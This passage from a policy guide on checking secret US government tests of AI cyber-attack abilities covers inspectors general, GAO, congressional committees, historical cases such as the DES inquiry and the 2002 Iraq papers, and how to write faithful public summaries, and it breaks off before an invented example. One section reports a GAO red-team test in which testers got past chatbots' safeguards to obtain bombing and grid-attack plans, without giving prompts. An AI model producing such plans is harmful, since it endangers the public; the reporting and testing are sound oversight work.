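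Officials have disputed the definition of an urgent complaint before. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back for several weeks because Justice Department lawyers argued it fell outside the law. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as urgent.

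CAISSI's staff work for the Commerce Department, so they would normally take complaints to its inspector general. Any of them on loan to the NSA can also use the intelligence route. A complaint to a reporter has none of these protections, and it may be a crime if it contains classified information.

### The dismissals of January 2025

The independence of inspectors general depends partly on how easily the president can remove them. On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired 17 of them, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments. They received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). Those fired included Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA.

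After Trump dismissed two inspectors general during his first term, Congress tightened the removal rules in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2025). The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason for each removal. Trump gave neither, and Storch and seven others sued.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and fired them again 30 days later, and she did not consider the loss of those 30 days irreparable. Greenblatt, one of the fired officials, pointed out in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025) that she left open whether the notice requirement is constitutional.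 Reyes also put the claim for back pay on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member.

The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling doesn't obviously apply to the rules for firing inspectors general, because Congress has not restricted the president's reasons for firing them but has required him to state those reasons in advance.

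The Commerce post is particularly relevant because its holder oversees CAISSI. In September 2026 GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* found that an acting official had held the post longer than the law allows. In early December Senate committees considered nominees for six inspector general posts, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), but none of those posts covers the AI tests.

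Before asking for a review, a requester should check who the inspector general is and whether the appointment is permanent. An acting inspector general has the same powers but may be hoping the administration will nominate them for the permanent post. Career auditors and investigators do most of the work, and they usually stay when the inspector general leaves.

### What GAO can see

The president can't fire GAO's head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. This makes GAO more independent than any inspector general. In November 2026, a Senate committee held a hearing on Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for the next Comptroller General.

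Agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their work, under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If an agency delays, the Comptroller General can send a formal request, and the agency has 20 days to respond. GAO can then sue most agencies, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must generally cooperate with GAO but may withhold material about core work such as collecting and analysing intelligence.

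The NSA would probably rely on these exceptions. GAO could reply that testing an American company's product is not foreign intelligence, especially when Trump's order expects agencies to share some results with developers. Starting with Commerce, the Treasury and CISA would be easier, because they can't refuse as readily and may have copies of some of the NSA's conclusions.

GAO has also long published what it can from secret work, giving Congress the full report and then issuing a public version without the sensitive details. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* describes one such public version, about the TSA, which screens airline passengers. The public learned that a process set up in 2015 to fix weaknesses found in covert tests had not yet resolved any of them, but not what the weaknesses were. A similar report on AI could reveal how many flaws the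 NSA had found in utilities' equipment and how many the owners had repaired.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026 GAO tested AI models without asking any agency for access and without the companies' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. It then picked the four most used chatbots as of April (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

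GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each of the four chatbots took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged usable. Two gave instructions for a vehicle bomb, one planned a drone attack on the grid, and one planned an attack on the grid with firearms. The plans named specific places, and some gave dates. Each chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the grid attacks would have an effect.

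GAO withheld the prompts, the instructions and the name of the chatbot that produced each plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. Company representatives said that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his team had still got what it wanted. All four companies said they had improved their products since the test.

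Some of the reaction went further than GAO's finding. Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. But GAO acknowledged that the time would vary with the user's experience, and its testers knew how to get around safeguards. GAO also wrote that the information was not new, and that the chatbots had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Its published summary does not describe a comparison group that tried to write the same plans with a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much time the chatbots saved.

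Each chatbot was tested only once, so the results can't show which product is safest or how often an attempt would succeed. Anthropic objected to GAO's comparison of the models. The grid scenarios involved physical attacks, so they provide no evidence about hacking.

Even so, the test is a useful precedent because it shows that GAO can check a technical claim itself when the model is on public sale. GAO could buy access to a model that the NSA had secretly judged dangerous and test it on a replica control system that contained nothing sensitive. That would not verify the NSA's result, but a large difference between the two results would give Congress a good reason to ask for the logs.

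### Five questions for an inspector general

A request for a review works best when records and interviews can answer it. These questions would suit a secret finding that a model can disrupt water utilities:

1. **Do the logs support the number in the report?** The inspector general should ask whether the testers left out any runs and who approved changes to the count.
2. **Did anyone on the team disagree, and who heard about it?** The answer should cover emails and deleted drafts as well as the final report.
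3. **Who classified each part, and what damage did that person describe?** If that person described no specific damage, the inspector general should ask the agency to review the marking.
4. **Did officials describe the finding in the same way to everyone?** The inspector general could compare the test report with the briefings for the White House, Congress and the developer. This would have been a good question about Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test.
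5. **What did the government do because of the finding, and under what authority?** The file should show whether the NSA director consulted the officials named in Trump's order, and whether anyone used the result to delay a model that the company was legally free to release.

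## Using the congressional committees

Congress can refuse to fund the NSA's next test if the last one was flawed, whereas an inspector general can only recommend a fix. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence do most of the secret oversight. Their members can read classified findings and write rules for the tests into law. The committees' main weakness is that they usually learn about a programme from the agency that runs it.

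### What agencies must tell the committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. Agency heads have a similar duty, and they must hand over relevant material when either committee asks for it. They can't refuse on the grounds that telling the committees would be a leak. But the law also calls for "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and officials have relied on this to limit how much they disclose or how many people they brief.

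The NSA might argue that testing an American company's model is cybersecurity work, not an intelligence activity. It would be contradicting itself if it had also told the Government Accountability Office that the same tests were intelligence and therefore off limits. A committee that hears this argument should ask the NSA to put it in writing.

The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December would be a good test of the duty. VandeHei reports that officials and the leading AI companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. It is not publicly known when anyone told the intelligence committees. A member could ask for the date of the first notice and a list of who received it.

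### Who may read what

Members of Congress have access to classified information through their office and don't need a security clearance, but their staff do. A senator who reads a classified test report may therefore be unable to discuss it with the aide who knows most about computers, if that aide lacks one.

Access also depends on the committee. The Senate Intelligence Committee has 17 members, but any senator may read the classified annex to its yearly bill. In the House, a member who is not on the Intelligence Committee needs its permission to read the equivalent annex.

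The president can sometimes limit briefings on covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad, to eight members of Congress. These are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Testing an AI model in a laboratory is not a covert action, so this rule gives no clear basis for restricting a briefing about it. Agencies have also briefed only the four senior committee members on other sensitive subjects, but this custom has no basis in law.

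Members of Congress may be unable to judge what they hear in a restricted briefing. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice-chair of the Senate committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's secret surveillance programme. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney that day, he said he felt unable to fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A senator who heard in a similar briefing that a model had breached 34 of 40 water systems would have the same problem.

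### What the committees can do

#### Control the money

The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A classified schedule sets out how much each programme may spend, and it becomes law along with the public bill. The Appropriations committees, which provide the money, also receive the schedule.

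Congress can attach conditions to that money. For example, it could withhold a quarter of the AI testing budget until outside engineers have read the logs. Congress could set that condition in a public law, or the committees could put it in secret text if the budget is classified.

Classified text can also make Congress harder to oversee. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed two changes to the Senate committee's classified annex. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. The public can see how each senator voted but not what Wyden wanted to change.

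#### Demand evidence

The committees can hold public or private hearings and require an agency to report by a certain date. A reporting requirement should name the evidence the committee wants. If it asks only for "an assessment of AI cyber threats", the NSA can satisfy it with a few pages of conclusions.

Both committees can issue subpoenas, but these work better against companies than against the NSA. If an official refuses to comply on the president's instructions, the Senate can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena excludes officials who claim a governmental privilege with the executive branch's approval. AI companies don't have this protection, so a committee that wants the NSA's messages to a developer might get them more easily from the developer.

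The Senate can also question nominees before it confirms them. The 2027 bill would add the NSA's deputy director to the positions that require Senate confirmation.

#### Release a secret

The resolution that created the Senate committee in 1976 lets it publish classified information. The committee first votes to release the information and notifies the president. It can publish after five days unless the president personally objects in writing and certifies that the harm would outweigh the public interest. If the president objects, the committee can refer the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can approve the release.

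The committee is not known to have ever used this procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. The procedure may still give the committee some bargaining power, since officials might rather agree on a summary than risk a vote.

The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor, but the Senate can discipline a member who reveals a secret without its approval. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret material that this was wrong, but he did not correct it in public. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents.

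### Which committee has the evidence

Congress divides its oversight by agency, and a finding about AI and water systems involves several agencies. These are the main committees for each part of the work.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's tests | Intelligence, Armed Services | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| CISA and warnings to utilities | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
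| The Treasury's part in the tests | Banking | Financial Services |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls on models | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Electricity | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce |
| Drinking water | Environment and Public Works | Energy and Commerce |

The Senate Intelligence Committee could ask for the NSA's logs, but its staff may not know how long a town can manage without a pump. Staff on the Environment and Public Works Committee are more likely to know, but may not be allowed to read the logs. Senator Warner described the NSA's test of Mythos at a hearing of the Banking Committee, which does not oversee the NSA.

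Some members sit on more than one of these committees. Senate rules reserve places on the Intelligence Committee for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, but not for members of the committees that oversee CISA, the Commerce Department's testing centre or the utilities.

Secrecy can separate even committees that work closely together. In its August report, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that barriers between military and intelligence programmes on space "impede oversight", but it valued one-time permission to learn about some military programmes. Two or three staff from each committee could receive the same kind of permission for a joint closed hearing on an AI finding. The chairs should agree beforehand on who will write the questions and who will keep the documents.

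### The 1978 encryption inquiry

The Senate committee has checked a disputed technical claim about the NSA before. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, needed a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM proposed one, the NSA evaluated it, and in January 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Critics suspected that the NSA could break DES by trying every possible key. The key was 56 bits long, which gave about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine, which the NSA might have been able to afford, could find the right one in about a day. Critics also wondered whether the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables DES used to replace one group of bits with another, because the government kept some of the reasons for their design secret.

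#### What the committee reported

The committee's staff had clearances and could investigate the NSA's role using classified information that Diffie and Hellman couldn't see. They wrote a classified study, and the committee published a short unclassified summary in April 1978. It found that the NSA had:

- "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient";
- "indirectly assisted in the development of the S-box structures";
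- certified that, as far as it knew, DES had no statistical or mathematical weakness.

The committee also concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. Most of the scientists consulted thought DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years.

#### How the summary held up

Evidence published later mostly supports the committee's finding on tampering. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. DES resisted it surprisingly well, and many changes to the S-boxes made the cipher weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that IBM's team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept this secret because publishing the design rules would have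 revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers.

The secret rules had therefore made DES stronger. Nobody has found a backdoor, but Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack in 1993. His improved version of 1994 needed about nine trillion blocks of known plaintext. His attack doesn't contradict the NSA's certification, which covered only the weaknesses the agency knew about.

The committee was less candid about the key in its summary. According to a secret NSA history, since declassified, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The committee's statement that the NSA "convinced" IBM was accurate, but it omitted that the NSA had wanted a much weaker cipher.

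Each bit doubles the number of keys, so eight bits change the work by a factor of 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256. The machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in 1998 would have needed about 13 minutes for a similar search with a 48-bit key and about 20 months with a 64-bit key.

The NSA history also describes the agency as working closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes, which sounds like more than indirect help. It is not clear whether the committee's staff knew about the 48-bit request and left it out, or never found it.

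A committee checking an AI finding should ask what the NSA wanted and did not get. If the NSA asked a developer to delay a model for six months and settled for one month, a summary reporting only the agreed delay would be accurate but would hide how worried the NSA had been.

### What current laws and bills would require

#### The intelligence law for 2026

Congress passed the 2026 intelligence law in December 2025 as part of the yearly defence law. The intelligence law banned the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' national security systems. It also required the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and to report to Congress on it. Both provisions concern the security of AI systems rather than a model's ability to attack a power grid. President Trump ordered the classified benchmarking six months later, so the law contains no reporting duty designed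 for it.

#### The Senate bill for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also predates Trump's order. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, only 13 days before the order. In the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Warner praised the bill for strengthening oversight of how intelligence agencies use AI. Most of its reporting duties concern that use, but several provisions would help someone checking a test.

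Section 703 would require the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set up a process to review the agencies' AI testing methods and benchmarks. The officer would have to ensure that these keep up with "the capabilities and impacts of systems being evaluated". The review could cover the NSA's tests of commercial models. But agency officials would conduct it, and the section does not require them to send the results to Congress.

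Section 704 comes closest to outside review. The NSA's AI Security Center would offer academic and private researchers a subsidised test-bed, where they could examine unreleased models if the developers agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. Researchers could use the test-bed to repeat part of an NSA test with their own tasks, but they would have no right to see the NSA's logs, so they couldn't show whether its testers had miscounted.

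Under Section 705, the committees would receive a secret report every 180 days on new ways that intelligence agencies planned to use AI. Each report would describe the testing already done, the testing still needed and whether the agencies could pay for it. A report might cover a plan to use a model against foreign networks, but it would not necessarily cover a finding that criminals could use the same model against an American utility.

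Section 710 concerns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. If a model found a flaw in a pump controller during a secret test, this process could determine whether the manufacturer heard about it. The section would require the NSA to brief the committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding and whether faster discovery changes the case for disclosure. The briefing would cover the volume of flaws, so a committee would have to ask about a particular controller.

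Two further provisions address gaps that earlier cases exposed. The first would require intelligence agencies to send the committees a copy of certain information as soon as they declassified it. The committee wrote that it had not historically received timely notice, so this would help staff compare the public version with the secret original. The second would give complainants a faster route to Congress by letting them go ahead if instructions on contacting the committees securely did not arrive within seven days.

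The bill calls for a written intelligence assessment 90 days before Commerce grants an export licence for certain AI technology. It does not require one before Commerce blocks a product, so it would not have covered Commerce's June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

#### The House intelligence bill

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, on 20 July. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the committee did so behind closed doors, which is normal for this bill. According to the committee's summary (2026), the bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand its role, and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats. It would also prohibit intelligence agencies from hiding financial information from the committees.

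CyberScoop reports that the bill would also order an outside assessment of how well intelligence agencies share information about cyber threats with state and local governments. This provision may matter more to utilities because local governments run many American water systems. The assessor could ask whether any warning from a secret AI test had reached a utility in a usable form.

#### The bill for CAISI

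H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with four co-sponsors. A week later the House Science Committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the committee's final changes, would let companies agree to "classified or unclassified evaluations" of risks such as hacking. Within 180 days, the centre would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. Trump's order lets the NSA's threshold stay secret, so the bill would give developers a public definition, which they lack now.

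The rules on results are weaker. The director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign systems but doesn't have to. Information from a company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only if the company agreed. Publications would follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as practicable. There is no provision for outside reviewers to check a classified evaluation.

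The centre would report every year to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees on its budget, its priorities and emerging AI abilities that could affect national security. The bill does not require the centre to send those committees individual evaluations, or to send the yearly report to the intelligence committees. If the centre and the NSA reached different conclusions about a model, the two sets of committees might never compare them.

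#### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills is known to have become law. The Senate committee published its report on S. 4615 on 5 August. In early August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, listed the committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363. Congress often adds the intelligence bill to the yearly defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported in mid-October that the defence bill had passed the full House but had only passed committee in the Senate.

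This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. A member who wants a review of the NSA's tests could try to add it to the defence bill, since both of this year's intelligence bills leave room for a clearer reporting duty.

### Senator Budd's letter and the August complaints

On 26 June, the day after the House Science Committee's vote, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about CAISI's publications. Budd sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet his letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* article as its source for the order to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He may have already known about the order and chosen a source he could quote in public. But the order concerned a Commerce agency, which the Intelligence Committee does not oversee, so officials may not have told him.

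Budd sent copies to the NSA's director, the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. He did not ask for the instruction itself, the reasons for it or an end date. He set no deadline for a reply, and no public reply is known.

The House Science Committee's bill would not guarantee the publication Budd asked for either, because a director under pressure from the White House could decide that publication was not "appropriate". Requiring the director to publish a summary within 60 days, or tell Congress why not, would make a quiet pause much harder.

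On 5 August, two days after the White House finished its unpublished framework, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that other lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Such criticism puts some pressure on officials but does not oblige them to produce a document. A committee chair could request the framework in writing, set a deadline, and schedule a hearing for the day after it.

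### What the NSA spends on the tests

The public evidence does not show that the NSA spends billions of dollars on testing models, though press reports that spy agencies want billions for AI can give that impression. The Next Web reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion emergency request for the advanced chips that intelligence agencies need to run AI on classified networks. That is equal to about 11% of the 2027 request for the whole National Intelligence Program. But it was a request, it covered the CIA and other agencies as well as the NSA, and analysts could use the same chips for everyday work such as translating documents.

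The intelligence committees could ask how much was spent on the benchmarking alone, since no public figure exists, and they should also ask what the money bought. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a chip shortage had hampered the NSA, the CIA and other agencies in testing or using the newest models. A test with too few chips might stop after 20 attempts when a determined attacker would make 2,000, which would make a finding that a model could *not* break into a system much less reassuring.

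The House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, one 450th of the emergency request. The two sums pay for different things, but with so much less money, Commerce would probably struggle to repeat an NSA test that needed a lot of computing power.

### Can the committees check an agency they depend on?

The strongest objection to relying on the committees is that members don't know what the NSA has left out of a briefing, so they can't ask about a failed run that it didn't mention. Each committee also has only a few dozen staff to oversee 18 intelligence agencies, and most members have no technical training. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the Pentagon often hides even basic information from Congress about the AI systems it adopts and how well they work. It adds that some systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check them.

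A committee can reduce this dependence if its staff get the underlying records. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA assured Congress that its harsh interrogations were effective. Senate Intelligence Committee staff later spent years examining more than six million pages of CIA records, and in 2014 the committee concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information. The CIA disputed some of the conclusions, and most of the committee's Republicans opposed them, but the debate could now draw on documents as well as what officials had said in briefings.

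That inquiry took more than five years, and an AI model would be long out of date by then. A review of one AI test should be far smaller. Two staff members could compare a random sample of the logs with the reported total in a few weeks, if at least one of them understood how the testers scored a breach.

Committees can also bring in outside experts. In the late 1990s the Senate committee set up a Technical Advisory Group of scientists and executives with clearances. The group examined the NSA and warned that it was falling behind as communications became digital. Its members worked for the committee, so the NSA could not choose them or edit their advice.

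A similar group for AI would need people who understand models, hacking and industrial equipment. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies and would have to stay out of reviews of their own or a competitor's model. Getting security clearances for the others might take months. In its August report, however, the Senate committee supported faster clearances or one-time access for leading AI researchers so that they could learn about foreign threats. The same kind of access would let them read a test report.

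Outside experts still can't help if the agency withholds the logs. The committee should settle access to them before the next budget and make part of the testing money depend on it. It should ask for the records an inspector general would request, starting with the failed runs. If the NSA will provide only another briefing, members should treat the finding as unchecked.

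## Writing a public summary that matches the secret report

Most people will read only the public summary, however well a committee or panel has checked the secret finding. A summary of a sound finding can still mislead, because officials choose what to leave out and few readers can compare it with the secret report.

### Annexes and summaries

Congress usually requires agencies to submit reports on sensitive subjects in unclassified form but allows a classified annex. The agency writes the main text for readers without clearances and puts only the secret details in the annex, so officials have to decide which details to withhold.

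If an agency writes a secret report first and summarises it later, officials have to decide what to reveal. Months may have passed, and the people writing the summary may not have run the tests. They also have to reword the findings, which can change the meaning.

Putting details in a classified annex can also mislead readers. An agency could write in the main text that a model can open circuit breakers, and mention only in the annex that the model needed a stolen password to do it. A reader with a clearance should check whether anything in the annex would change how an outsider understands the main text. The agency may also send the unclassified text to a committee without publishing it.

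Trump's order on AI testing requires neither a public report nor a summary. The 2026 defence law, in a section reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the Pentagon to assess its own major AI systems by January 2028 and brief the defence committees, but does not require it to publish anything. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is closer to the usual formula. It would require the Pentagon to send Congress a yearly report on advanced AI, with a classified annex on subjects such as China's military AI. It would also require entirely secret yearly assessments of rivals' military AI.

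### What a summary has to keep

A summary can be far shorter than the secret report and still be accurate if it keeps five things:

- the claim, no broader than in the secret report;
- how confident the authors are;
- the test conditions, such as what access the testers gave the model;
- the main dissent, including who disagreed and why;
- what officials left out, in general terms, and their reason.

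Confidence is easy to confuse with likelihood. Analysts can be highly confident that an attack has only a 2% chance of working, or have little confidence in their estimate that it has a 50% chance. A summary should give both the likelihood and the analysts' confidence in it.

### The Iraq papers of 2002

On 1 October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, American intelligence agencies finished a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The fullest comparison of the two is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

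| Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that" Iraq has some biological weapons agents | Iraq has them |
| "We have little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, which is probably 100 to 500 tonnes | The stockpile is probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| The Energy Department thinks certain aluminium tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
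| Air Force intelligence disagrees that Iraq is building drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals | "Most analysts" think one drone is probably for biological weapons |
| Iraq might use biological weapons on American soil if the regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | Iraq could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. It also pointed out that the Energy Department and Air Force intelligence were widely seen as the leading experts on the questions where they dissented.

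#### Why officials made the changes

The public paper began as a separate document, which a senior CIA official's office requested in May 2002, after a White House meeting and four months before senators requested the secret estimate. Officials later decided that the draft's own summary was too weak and replaced it with an edited version of the estimate's key judgements. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats the early drafts as evidence that the government was building public support for an invasion before it had the intelligence.

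The official in charge of the paper gave the committee a more ordinary explanation for the missing caveats. He had told the analyst to avoid "we" because nobody had decided which agency would put its name to the paper. He called this only a matter of style and thought readers would understand from the heading "key judgments" that the statements were assessments. But a similar paper the government published in 1998 used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

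Officials had a weak security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed. They worried that if Iraq learned an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use rockets as a cover story. But Iraq had already told international inspectors in 1996 that it used such tubes for rockets, and the public paper itself mentioned conventional weapons. Leaving out the Energy Department's name mainly hid how well qualified the doubters were.

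"Most" was misleading too. The four agencies that had weighed all the available evidence on the tubes were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for the nuclear programme, while the Energy and State departments did not. The "most agencies" in the secret estimate included two others, one of them the NSA, that collect intelligence but don't do this kind of analysis.

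Some caveats had disappeared before anyone edited the estimate for the public. Its key judgements stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but CIA analysts later told the committee that "we judge" or "we assess" would have been more accurate. The body of the estimate was more careful, though a State Department analyst said that many readers never get past the key judgements. Anyone checking a public summary should therefore compare it with the whole secret report.

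Congress voted to authorise the war a week after the public paper came out. According to the National Security Archive, the White House released an extract of the secret estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion, and the CIA released another version in June 2004.

#### The aluminium tubes

A public summary that accurately reflected the secret estimate on Iraq would still have been wrong. Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it.

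In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, each 81 mm across and 900 mm long. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Within about a month, the Energy Department had found that Iraq used similar tubes in an 81 mm rocket and had more than 66,000 of them in 1996.

The CIA wrote that the tubes' dimensions "match" a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. But the tubes had walls 3.3 mm thick, compared with 1 mm in Zippe's design, and were nearly three times as long. The secret estimate also described the alloy as considerably more expensive than other materials, but Pentagon rocket engineers told the committee that aluminium was one of the cheapest materials for the job.

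The CIA also had contractors spin the tubes to see whether they could survive in a centrifuge. In January 2003 it described five tests, including one in which part of a tube spun at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. After questions from the Energy Department, it issued a correction in May, after the invasion. There had been 31 tests, and the successful run had lasted 65 minutes. In three other tests the tubes spun faster but bent out of shape.

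The 31 tests may not all have been attempts at full speed, so "one in 31" is not a reliable success rate. Even so, the corrected report was much less impressive. The Energy Department pointed out that a working centrifuge has to run for years, so a tube should survive about 20% above its operating speed, or 108,000 revolutions per minute. The fastest test reached 100,100. When the committee asked why the CIA had not consulted the department, the CIA's analyst replied that the testing was the agency's own and that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

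The committee concluded that the tubes were for rockets. If the public paper had kept the Energy Department's dissent, readers would have known that the government's own nuclear experts doubted the tubes were for a nuclear program.

### The grid study that took five years to publish

The Iraq paper came out quickly and was misleading. By contrast, the government withheld an entire study of the power grid to protect a few pages.

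The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) examines how terrorists might attack the grid and how to limit the damage. According to its foreword, DHS paid for the study, and a committee of engineers, utility executives and others worked on it from 2004 to 2007, gathering information from public sources. The committee was deliberately vague about some weaknesses so that terrorists could not use the study as a "cookbook".

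The council planned to publish the report by the end of 2007, but its contract required a DHS security review first. In August 2008 DHS classified the entire report. The committee believed the report contained nothing restricted, so the council asked for the classification guidance behind the decision, but DHS did not provide it. In August 2010 the council formally requested a new review, and two years later DHS cleared everything except several pages, which people with clearances can read. The report came out in November 2012.

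The council published the 2007 findings largely unchanged and planned a workshop to cover what had happened since. The main change was that DHS had reversed its decision, and the foreword does not explain why. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the department's classification policy had recently become somewhat more streamlined, which may have helped. Large blackouts in the American Southwest in 2011 and in India in 2012 had made the subject more urgent, but the foreword does not link them to the reversal.

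The secrecy mainly affected private companies, which own more than 90% of the American grid. While the study was secret, DHS used it to help plan research on a transformer that utilities could install quickly after an attack. In 2008, DHS might have been able to put the sensitive pages in a classified annex and publish the rest, four years before the study came out. Some of the other pages may have been more sensitive then, but DHS has not shown that.

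### Checking a summary line by line

Someone who did not write the summary should check it, because writers tend to read their own sentences as they meant them. The checker needs access to the full secret report and should take these steps:

1. **Start from the summary.** Find the passage in the secret report that supports each sentence, and note any sentence that is broader, more certain or vaguer than the original.
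2. **Start again from the secret report.** List every caveat, test condition and dissent, and look for each one in the summary.
3. **Ask for a written reason for each omission.** A security reason should describe the damage that publication would do. Style is not a good reason to remove a caveat.
4. **Ask the dissenters.** The people who disagreed should confirm that the summary describes their view fairly.
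5. **Test it on a new reader.** Ask a colleague who has not seen the secret report what the model can do and under what conditions. If the answer is wrong, the summary needs rewriting.

The first two steps catch different mistakes. In 2002, a reviewer who started from the public paper would have found the added words about the American homeland, while one who started from the secret estimate would have noticed that the Air Force dissent was missing from the public paper.

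#### An invented example

Suppose a secret report on an AI model contains this paragraph:

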